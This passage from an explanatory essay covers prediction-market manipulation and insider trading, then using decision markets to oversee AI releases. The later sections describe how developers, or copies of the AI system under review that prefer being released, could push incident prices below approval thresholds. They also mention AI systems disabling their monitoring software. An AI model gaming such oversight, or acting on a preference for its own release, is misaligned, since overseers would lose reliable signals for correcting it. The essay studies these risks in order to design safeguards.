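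Bettors can also target the information that the vote relies on. In November 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, whose maps of the front line in Ukraine decided some Polymarket contracts, admitted that someone had made an unauthorized edit to its map. The edit showed a Russian advance just before a contract on the town of Myrnohrad was due to settle. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, wrote that people with money on a Polymarket contract had threatened him to try to make him change a report about an Iranian missile.

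Informed traders can't correct a bad settlement, and they have a strong incentive to anticipate it. If an event has clearly happened but traders see only a 40 percent chance that the voters who settle the market will agree, the price will be about 40 cents. That price may be an excellent forecast of the vote while being useless as a report of the event. An AI trader that reads the rules more closely than anyone else will make the price follow the expected vote, rather than the event, even more closely.

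*Prediction Laundering*, which follows Polymarket contracts from creation to settlement, argues that the process consistently favors people with money and technical knowledge. An exchange could reduce that advantage by barring anyone with a position from voting on the result and by requiring two independent sources for each result. If the sources disagree, the exchange should delay settlement. Requiring a second source would also make it less useful to threaten a single reporter.

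### Trading on secrets

The best-known insider case concerns the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, Army soldier Gannon Ken Van Dyke helped plan the operation, opened a Polymarket account in late December and bet about $33,034 on contracts about Venezuela. He allegedly made about $409,881. If so, he paid an average of roughly 7.5 cents for each dollar he collected, which means other traders had considered these events very unlikely.

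His purchases would have pushed prices toward the truth and helped anyone who used those prices as a forecast, which could have included Venezuela's armed forces. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) makes this point about military markets in general. It examined 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes on Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets.

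Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that under US law, the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule creates no general duty to reveal private information. Trading on such information is usually illegal only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it. A soldier who has signed a nondisclosure agreement clearly has such a duty, but it is much less clear that the fraternity brothers who bet on Jeff Bezos's Super Bowl plans did. Exchanges' own rules are often stricter than the law.

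The Van Dyke case was the first in which the CFTC filed insider-trading charges over event contracts (Axios, *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid*, 2026). Van Dyke's trial was due to begin on December 7, 2026 (Cohen, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, 2026). The judge left it to the trial to settle whether the contracts are legally swaps, a type of financial contract the CFTC regulates (Tupikova, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, 2026).

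New accounts later made hundreds of thousands of dollars by betting that the United States and Iran would reach a ceasefire on April 7, and the White House warned its staff not to trade on private information (Golden, *U.S. soldier charged with using classified intel*). By August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026). In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of small, correct bets on who would be the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary*, 2026).

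An AI trader could do similar harm without breaking any duty. If it inferred a coming raid from flight records and other public data, its bets could warn the target just as a soldier's would. Punishing leaks wouldn't prevent this. To avoid this harm, an exchange would have to refuse to list such contracts and give up the forecasts they provide.

AI traders also make insiders harder to find. An agent that places 1,000 bets at 5 cents on events with a 10 percent chance will win about 100 of them, and each win may look like insider trading. The operator should look at the losing bets too. This agent would have about 900, while an insider who trades only on secrets would have very few. The operator could also require AI accounts to record the sources behind each forecast when they trade, so that an honest agent can show how it reached its conclusion.

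### Defenses against a capable opponent

Many common alarms work only against careless traders. Van Dyke bet only on Venezuela from a new account and, according to prosecutors, asked Polymarket to delete it three days after the raid. Alarms for new accounts, unusually large trades or pairs of accounts that trade back and forth are cheap and worth having, but a capable opponent can learn to avoid triggering them. Better defenses raise the cost of manipulation even if the manipulator knows exactly how they work.

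A deep subsidy makes it expensive to push the price, as long as someone can correct it. The sponsor should compare what a push would cost a manipulator with what they could gain from a misleading price, and should use a smaller subsidy where one person could change the outcome.

Averaging the price over time also makes manipulation more expensive. If traders correct a 20-point push within an hour, the push moves a 24-hour average by less than one point. To move the average by the full 20 points, the manipulator would have to push the price again every hour, at an expected cost of 24 × $1,540, or about $37,000. But averaging does little when nobody corrects the price, as in many of Rasooly and Rozzi's markets, and the average reflects real news more slowly than the current price does.

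Position limits restrict honest traders as well as manipulators. With a limit of 5,000 contracts and b at $10,000, one trader could push a price down from 30 percent to only about 21 percent. But if three people together pushed it to 10 percent, at least three others would have to trade to restore it. The limit must also apply to people rather than accounts, so the exchange must verify who owns each account.

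Disclosure helps other traders decide how much to trust a trade that moves the price. In the earlier example, they thought there was a 10 percent chance that the best forecaster was manipulating, and corrected the price to 12 percent. If they learned that the forecaster's owner would gain from a low price and raised that chance to 60 percent, they would correct the price to 22 percent. The exchange should disclose specific interests and avoid vague warnings. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) found in an experiment that suspicion of manipulation made managers ignore useful prices and choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating.

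These defenses all work better when several traders with different models and sources can afford to correct the price. An operator can test whether it has enough such traders by repeating Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on its own exchange, with its regulator's permission and after telling customers that it runs such tests. With b at $10,000, pushing 50 correct prices from 30 percent to 25 percent would cost about $3,200. If most of the prices are still wrong a week later, a manipulator could distort prices for that long too.

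## Using market prices to oversee AI systems

A wrong price does more damage when someone acts on it. Suppose an overseer, such as a regulator or a company's safety board, has to decide whether a developer may release a new AI system. It opens a market on whether the system, if released, will cause a serious incident in its first year, and blocks the release if the price is above 10 cents. This is a decision market, in which someone decides whether to take an action based on a price conditional on that action. The overseer hopes AI traders will reveal dangers it has missed, but some of those traders may work for the developer or be copies of the system under review.

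### Four proposals

Hanson's *Futarchy* applies decision markets to government. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when a betting market "clearly estimates" that it would raise that measure. The estimate comes from comparing two prices, one for welfare if the proposal passes and one for welfare if it doesn't. Once the government decides, the exchange refunds the bets on the other option. Someone overseeing an AI system could use the same method to decide whether to release it, with bets on incidents instead of welfare. If the release went ahead, the record of incidents would settle the bets, and if it didn't, everyone would get a refund.

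In 2020, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed *AI safety via market making*, a way to train a model that involves no money. Suppose the question is whether some code is safe to run. One model predicts a 70 percent chance that a human reviewer will say yes. A second model tries to move the reviewer as far as possible from that prediction, perhaps by pointing out a line that sends passwords to an outside server. The first model updates its prediction, the second tries again, and they continue until the prediction stops changing. The first model acts as the market maker, and the second acts as a trader who profits by moving the price. The overseer keeps only the first model, which in the limit should predict what the reviewer would think after hearing every argument that could change their mind.

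Both models have to optimize only for the current step. A persuader that planned ahead would release its evidence in tiny pieces to collect a reward for each one. Hubinger also acknowledges that false arguments might convince the reviewer more than true ones. He suggests letting the persuader question earlier versions of itself and rewarding it for exposing their lies. This helps only if the persuader can expose a lie in a way the reviewer understands.

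*Vitalik: From Prediction Markets to Information Finance* (Buterin, 2024) proposes using markets to approximate expensive human judgments at lower cost. Having a trusted panel review everything an AI system does would be slow and costly. Instead, traders bet on what the panel would decide in each case, and the panel decides only a small sample, perhaps 1 in 10,000. For the other cases, the exchange refunds the bets or treats the average price as the answer. Buterin expects AI to make this practical, because an AI agent can afford to research a market with only $10 of volume.

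If the exchange refunds most bets, the bets it settles have to be very large. In the earlier LMSR example, with b at $400, an agent could earn back $8 of research spending by moving a price from 50 to 60 percent. The table shows what happens when the panel settles only a sample of such cases.

| Share of cases the panel settles | b needed | Agent's stake in each case | Sponsor's maximum loss in a settled case |
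|---|---|---|---|
| All | $400 | $89 | $277 |
| 1 in 100 | $40,000 | $8,900 | $27,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4 million | $890,000 | $2.8 million |

Averaged over all cases, the sponsor's maximum loss is still $277. But few agents could stake $890,000 on every case, so an overseer would probably need to review far more than 1 in 10,000 cases. Buterin suggests choosing cases at random, by highest volume, or both. For oversight, the sample should be at least partly random, because a manipulator could otherwise avoid review by keeping its trades small.

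*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market for questions whose answers nobody can check. It uses the last forecast in place of the true answer. Agents forecast one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so a 5 percent probability produces 20 forecasts on average. An agent makes money if its forecast was closer to the final one than the previous agent's was. The last few agents receive a flat fee, because too little new information arrives after their forecasts to check them.

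Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this market if the agents are rational, start with the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. Copies of one model violate the last condition if they share errors. A developer that controlled all the agents could also profit by having them lie. With b at $100, if the first agent raises the forecast that a system is safe from 50 to 99 percent and the others repeat 99, the first earns about $64 whether or not the system is safe.

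*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. It also discounts an apparent success, a market on whether scientific results would replicate. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders according to the final prices, which proved right about 75 percent of the time. But the traders had expected the replications to settle their bets, so they had the usual reasons to be honest.

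| Proposal | What AI agents forecast | Who or what settles it | What honesty depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision market | Incidents after a release | The record of incidents | Every decision having some chance |
| AI safety via market making | A reviewer's final opinion | The reviewer | Models that don't plan ahead, and a reviewer whom true arguments persuade best |
| Info finance | A panel's verdict | The panel, in a sample of cases | A partly random sample and a panel that AI can't fool |
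| Self-resolving market | Later agents' forecasts | The last agent | Agents with independent evidence |

### Which incident rate the price measures

A conditional price can be accurate and still mislead the overseer. Suppose half of a developer's systems are safe, with a 2 percent chance of an incident, and half are unsafe, with a 40 percent chance. After testing, the developer releases 90 percent of the safe systems and 10 percent of the unsafe ones, so out of 100 systems it releases 45 safe ones and 5 unsafe ones.

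Incident rate among released systems: (45 × 2% + 5 × 40%) ÷ 50 = 5.8%  
Incident rate if it released everything: (50 × 2% + 50 × 40%) ÷ 100 = 21%

If traders can't see the test results, a market on incidents conditional on release should settle at 5.8 cents. That price is accurate for a customer considering one of the released systems, but it would mislead an overseer deciding whether to let the developer skip its tests. An overseer who accepts any risk below 10 percent would agree, and the incident rate would rise to 21 percent.

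Selection can make a useful safety measure look harmful, just as a party elected during a bad economy can seem to cause a recession. For example, if developers use a safety monitor only on their riskiest systems, a market would forecast more incidents with the monitor than without it, even if the monitor works.

Supporters of decision markets can reply that the overseer should publish its evidence before trading ends. In the example, 50 systems pass the developer's tests and 50 fail. Traders who know the results would price an incident at 5.8 cents for a system that passed and 36.2 cents for one that failed. Each price is now the estimated chance of an incident if the developer released a system with that result, and the two average 21 percent. The bias returns only if the decision-maker knows something relevant that the traders don't.

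Alexander reports that forecasting experts have suggested using an AI to build a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether a system passed a particular test, produce 1,024 combinations. That is far too many for people to forecast, but an AI could do it at moderate expense. At least one company is trying something similar, but no study has tested how well it works. A market would struggle with 1,024 separate bets, since only one combination would occur and the exchange would have to refund the bets on the rest.

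Astral Codex Ten argues that one can simply ask an AI forecaster the causal question, because the AI has no money at stake and isn't trying to exploit the wording. But if the forecaster is a copy of the system under review, an overseer can't assume that it isn't trying to exploit the wording.

### Why a correct warning may earn nothing

Publishing the evidence gives no one a reason to price the failed systems accurately, because every bet on them is refunded if the overseer never releases them.

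*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives A a 60 percent chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80 percent chance. An expert thinks the right figures are 70 and 80. She can make money only by correcting the forecast for A, but the manager is about to hire B, which would cancel her bet on A. So she pushes the forecast for B below 70 percent, and the manager hires A, which lets her profit from her correction.

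The same incentive can lead a trader to hide the danger of an AI system. Suppose an LMSR market with b set to $10,000 prices an incident at 5 percent, and the overseer blocks the release if the price is above 10 percent. The last trader knows the real chance is 40 percent. If she raises the price to 40 percent, the overseer blocks the release and she gets her money back with no profit. If she stops at 9.9 percent, the release goes ahead and her expected profit is $2,415.

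According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm had shown that no scoring rule can ensure honest forecasts in a market whose sponsor always picks the action with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended this result to any decision rule that can give some action zero probability. In their remedy, the overseer gives every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the market prices, and divides each payment by the probability of the action it took. If a system had a 1 percent chance of release and the overseer releases it, all gains and losses are multiplied by 100.

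The table shows the trader's expected profit if the overseer goes against the price 1 percent of the time.

| Overseer's rule | She reports 40% | She reports 9.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the price | $0 | $2,415 |
| Go against it 1% of the time, ordinary payments | $56 | $2,391 |
| Go against it 1% of the time, adjusted payments | $5,561 | $2,415 |

Only the last rule makes the honest report more profitable, but it requires very large bets. If she reports 40 percent and the overseer happens to release the system, she wins about $2.1 million if there is an incident and loses about $460,000 if there isn't. She has to be able to cover that loss to earn an expected profit of $5,561, and Chen and colleagues assume that traders don't mind such risks. The sponsor's maximum loss rises from about $30,000 to $3 million, or to $30 million if the overseer cuts the chance of a random release to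 0.1 percent.

### Releasing dangerous systems at random

An overseer that blocks 1,000 systems a year, each with a 40 percent chance of an incident, would have to release about ten of them by lottery and accept about four incidents. That might be tolerable for customer-service bots that sometimes promise the wrong refund, but it would be indefensible for systems that could help someone make a biological weapon. Traders would also expect the overseer to cancel the lottery for very dangerous systems, so they would have no reason to report the most serious dangers.

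Randomly blocking safe systems would be less dangerous, but it doesn't solve the problem, because bets about a release pay only if the release happens. The overseer could instead release systems to a small group of users, but the price would then forecast only what happens in that group. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects that choosing at random forces the decision maker to take actions with worse forecasts, and proposes using proxy forecasts to avoid this.

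Buterin's panel offers a safer kind of lottery, because chance decides only which systems the panel examines, not which ones the public gets. The panel can examine a system that nobody will ever release, so a trader who correctly predicts that it will fail can still be paid. This also avoids much of the selection problem. But traders are now betting on the panel's verdict. If a system can hide a fault from the panel, a good AI trader will expect the panel to miss it, just as Polymarket traders price a disputed contract by how they expect the vote to go.

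### When the traders want the release

The traders considered so far cared only about their bets, but a developer also cares about the approval decision. By the earlier calculation, pushing an incident price from a correct 30 percent down to 10 has an expected cost of $1,540 when b is $10,000, and getting under the threshold would take only a slightly larger push. If approval is worth $10 million to the developer, b would have to be about $65 million for the expected cost of the push to match it. A sponsor that opened such a market at 50 percent could lose $45 million.

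Refunds make manipulation even cheaper. Suppose the developer pushes the price below the threshold and another trader restores it. The overseer then blocks the release, and the exchange refunds both of them. The developer has lost no money and can try again with its next system, and the other trader has earned nothing for her work. So when a correction succeeds, the manipulator does not pay the person who made it, as the usual argument assumes, unless the overseer uses a lottery or a sampled panel.

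Traders who could profit from correcting the error may still choose not to. Suppose only ten AI traders forecast well enough to notice it, and each belongs to a developer with systems awaiting approval. If each developer gains $50,000 from a lenient overseer, none will give that up to earn $1,540. Competition among the ten won't correct the price, since they all benefit from the same error. Copies of the system under review could also leave the error in place, even without payment, if their training had left them with a preference for being released.

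One capable trader with no stake in the release could restore the price with about $2,500, if the rules let her profit. An overseer could therefore gain more by funding one independent forecasting team than by attracting another hundred agents from the industry.

Traders with a stake in the decision can also exploit timing. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024), which studies group decisions where people have preferences as well as information, describes a participant who waits until the market has reached the right forecast and then changes it however she likes. An overseer can make this harder by closing the market at a random moment or using an average of earlier prices.

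Hanson defends markets by arguing that they should be compared with the institutions they would replace. He argues that governments often ignore relevant experts, and that experts put in charge would serve themselves. A safety board can also be lobbied. As evidence, he notes that orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts and that betting markets beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. But those prices were forecasts and didn't automatically decide anything, so they are weak evidence of how a market would perform if it could grant an approval worth thousands of times as much as the bets.

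### Forecasters who can change the outcome

An AI forecaster can influence an event just by publishing a forecast, because people react to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if the forecaster still believes it after seeing how people will react. The paper shows that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. In the paper's simulations, that forecast was often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percent.

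For example, suppose operators take more precautions when the forecast is higher:

Chance of an incident = 40% − half the forecast

The accurate forecast is 26.7 percent, because the operators respond to it by reducing the chance from 40 percent to 26.7 percent. But a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by forecasting 32.5 percent. The operators then reduce the chance to 23.75 percent, and an outcome is easier to predict when its chance is further from 50 percent. The forecaster's expected score improves from 0.196 to 0.189, although the forecast is almost 9 points too high.

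This error happens to make people safer, but it can also make them less safe. If the risk starts at 90 percent instead of 40, the accurate forecast is 60 percent, but a forecast of 57.5 percent scores best. The lower forecast leads operators to take fewer precautions, which raises the actual risk to 61.25 percent.

A strict threshold can leave no accurate forecast. Suppose the overseer lets the developer in the earlier example skip its tests whenever the price is below 10 percent. At a price of 5.8 percent, the developer skips its tests and the correct price becomes 21 percent, but at that price the developer has to test and the correct price returns to 5.8 percent. A gradual rule, such as inspecting more systems as the price rises, avoids this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules bring a forecaster's best report on a yes-or-no question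 as close to accurate as one likes. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds audits, in which someone checks afterward whether the expert misreported, and finds simple scoring rules that discourage manipulation. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers asking for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. This removes the feedback if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action. But the overseer still sees the result of only one action, so it again needs a way to reward honest forecasts about the others.

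A trader who can act in the world may cause the event she is betting on. The trader who raised the price from 5 to 40 percent in the earlier example holds about 25,400 contracts, so with ordinary payments she receives about $25,400 more if an incident occurs than if it doesn't. In 2009, Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied payment rules that never reward harmful actions. One such rule would promise her at least $25,400 if no incident occurs, but the sponsor would have to make similar promises to everyone who might cause one. The three researchers showed that in the worst case, the cost of avoiding harmful incentives grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. An overseer can save money by excluding agents that could cause an incident from the market, although those agents may also know the most about the risk.

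### Bets on catastrophe

Traders can't collect on a bet that a catastrophe will happen if the catastrophe destroys the exchange or kills them. Suppose traders think there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, and that money will still be useful in half of those cases. A contract that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens then has a 5 percent chance of paying out money they can use, while a dollar in cash has a 95 percent chance of being useful. The contract is therefore worth about 5.3 cents. If money would be useless after any catastrophe, the price should be close to zero whatever the risk, and an overseer could wrongly conclude that the risk is low.

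Two people can get around this by reversing the order of payment. The person who doubts the catastrophe pays $100 now, and the other repays a larger sum if it hasn't happened by an agreed date. Ignoring interest, the fair repayment is $111 if the risk is 10 percent and $101 if it is 1 percent. But over ten years, interest at 4 percent adds $48, so a small disagreement about interest rates would hide a 1 percent risk. The person who pays first also has to trust the other to have the money at the end.

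A self-resolving market could pay traders before any catastrophe, but its price would depend on what the last forecaster believed. Traders could instead bet on warning signs that would leave everyone able to collect their winnings, such as whether a system will disable its monitoring software during a test. Such a market can forecast the warning sign well, but the overseer still has to judge how often that sign leads to catastrophe, and traders earn nothing for estimating that correctly.

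### Trials with AI traders

Trials so far have tested parts of these proposals. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) had simulated agents learn by trading in a decision market. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and never learns what the other actions would have led to, much as an overseer never sees what a blocked system would have done. Unlike real oversight, though, a simulation can repeat a bad choice thousands of times without causing harm.

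*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) uses market making among language-model agents as an alternative to debate. It argues that agents that can't see earlier rounds can't carry out long-term schemes. Hiding earlier rounds addresses Hubinger's worry about a persuader that releases evidence slowly, but several agents can still make the same mistake or share a preference they learned in training.

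Begin and colleagues came closer to testing that risk with markets in which some agents bet against the truth, but nothing depended on the answers. A more useful trial would have AI agents price real but low-stakes decisions, such as whether to install a software update. The overseer could install some updates at random, secretly pay some agents whenever it approves an update, and check whether it can still identify the faulty updates from the prices.

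### Choosing how much to rely on the price

An overseer can use a price as an early warning, as one input among several, or as the sole basis for approval. The more weight it gives the price, the more conditions the market has to meet.

| Condition | Early warning | One input among several | Sole basis for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trustworthy person or record settles the bets while traders can still collect | Required | Required | Required |
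| Some capable traders have no stake in the decision | Helpful | Required | Required |
| Traders can see the evidence that the decision maker uses | Helpful | Required, or the overseer adjusts for selection | Required |
| A correct warning pays even if the overseer blocks the release | Not needed if the bets don't depend on release | Helpful | Required |
| Pushing the price past the threshold costs more than approval is worth | Not needed | Helpful | Required |
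| The overseer can reverse a wrong approval before it does serious harm | Not needed | Not needed | Required |

A market price works best as an early warning if a rise triggers an inspection but a low price never cancels one. A developer then gains little by pushing the price down, because the scheduled inspections happen anyway. A rival could push the price up to cause trouble, but this would lead to an unnecessary inspection rather than a dangerous release.

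An overseer should consider the market price alongside test results and the judgment of people who have examined the system. Buterin recommends reading prices together with the news, because a price that everyone trusted completely would be worth manipulating. The overseer should record its own estimate before looking at the price, so that it can later check whether the price improved its decisions.

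Some routine decisions could meet every condition for relying on the price alone. A company might use a market price to approve minor updates to a customer-service bot if it can undo an update within minutes and install a few rejected ones at random. The decision to release a powerful new AI system would fail at least two of the conditions, because the release may be worth billions of dollars to the developer and the overseer may not be able to reverse the harm.
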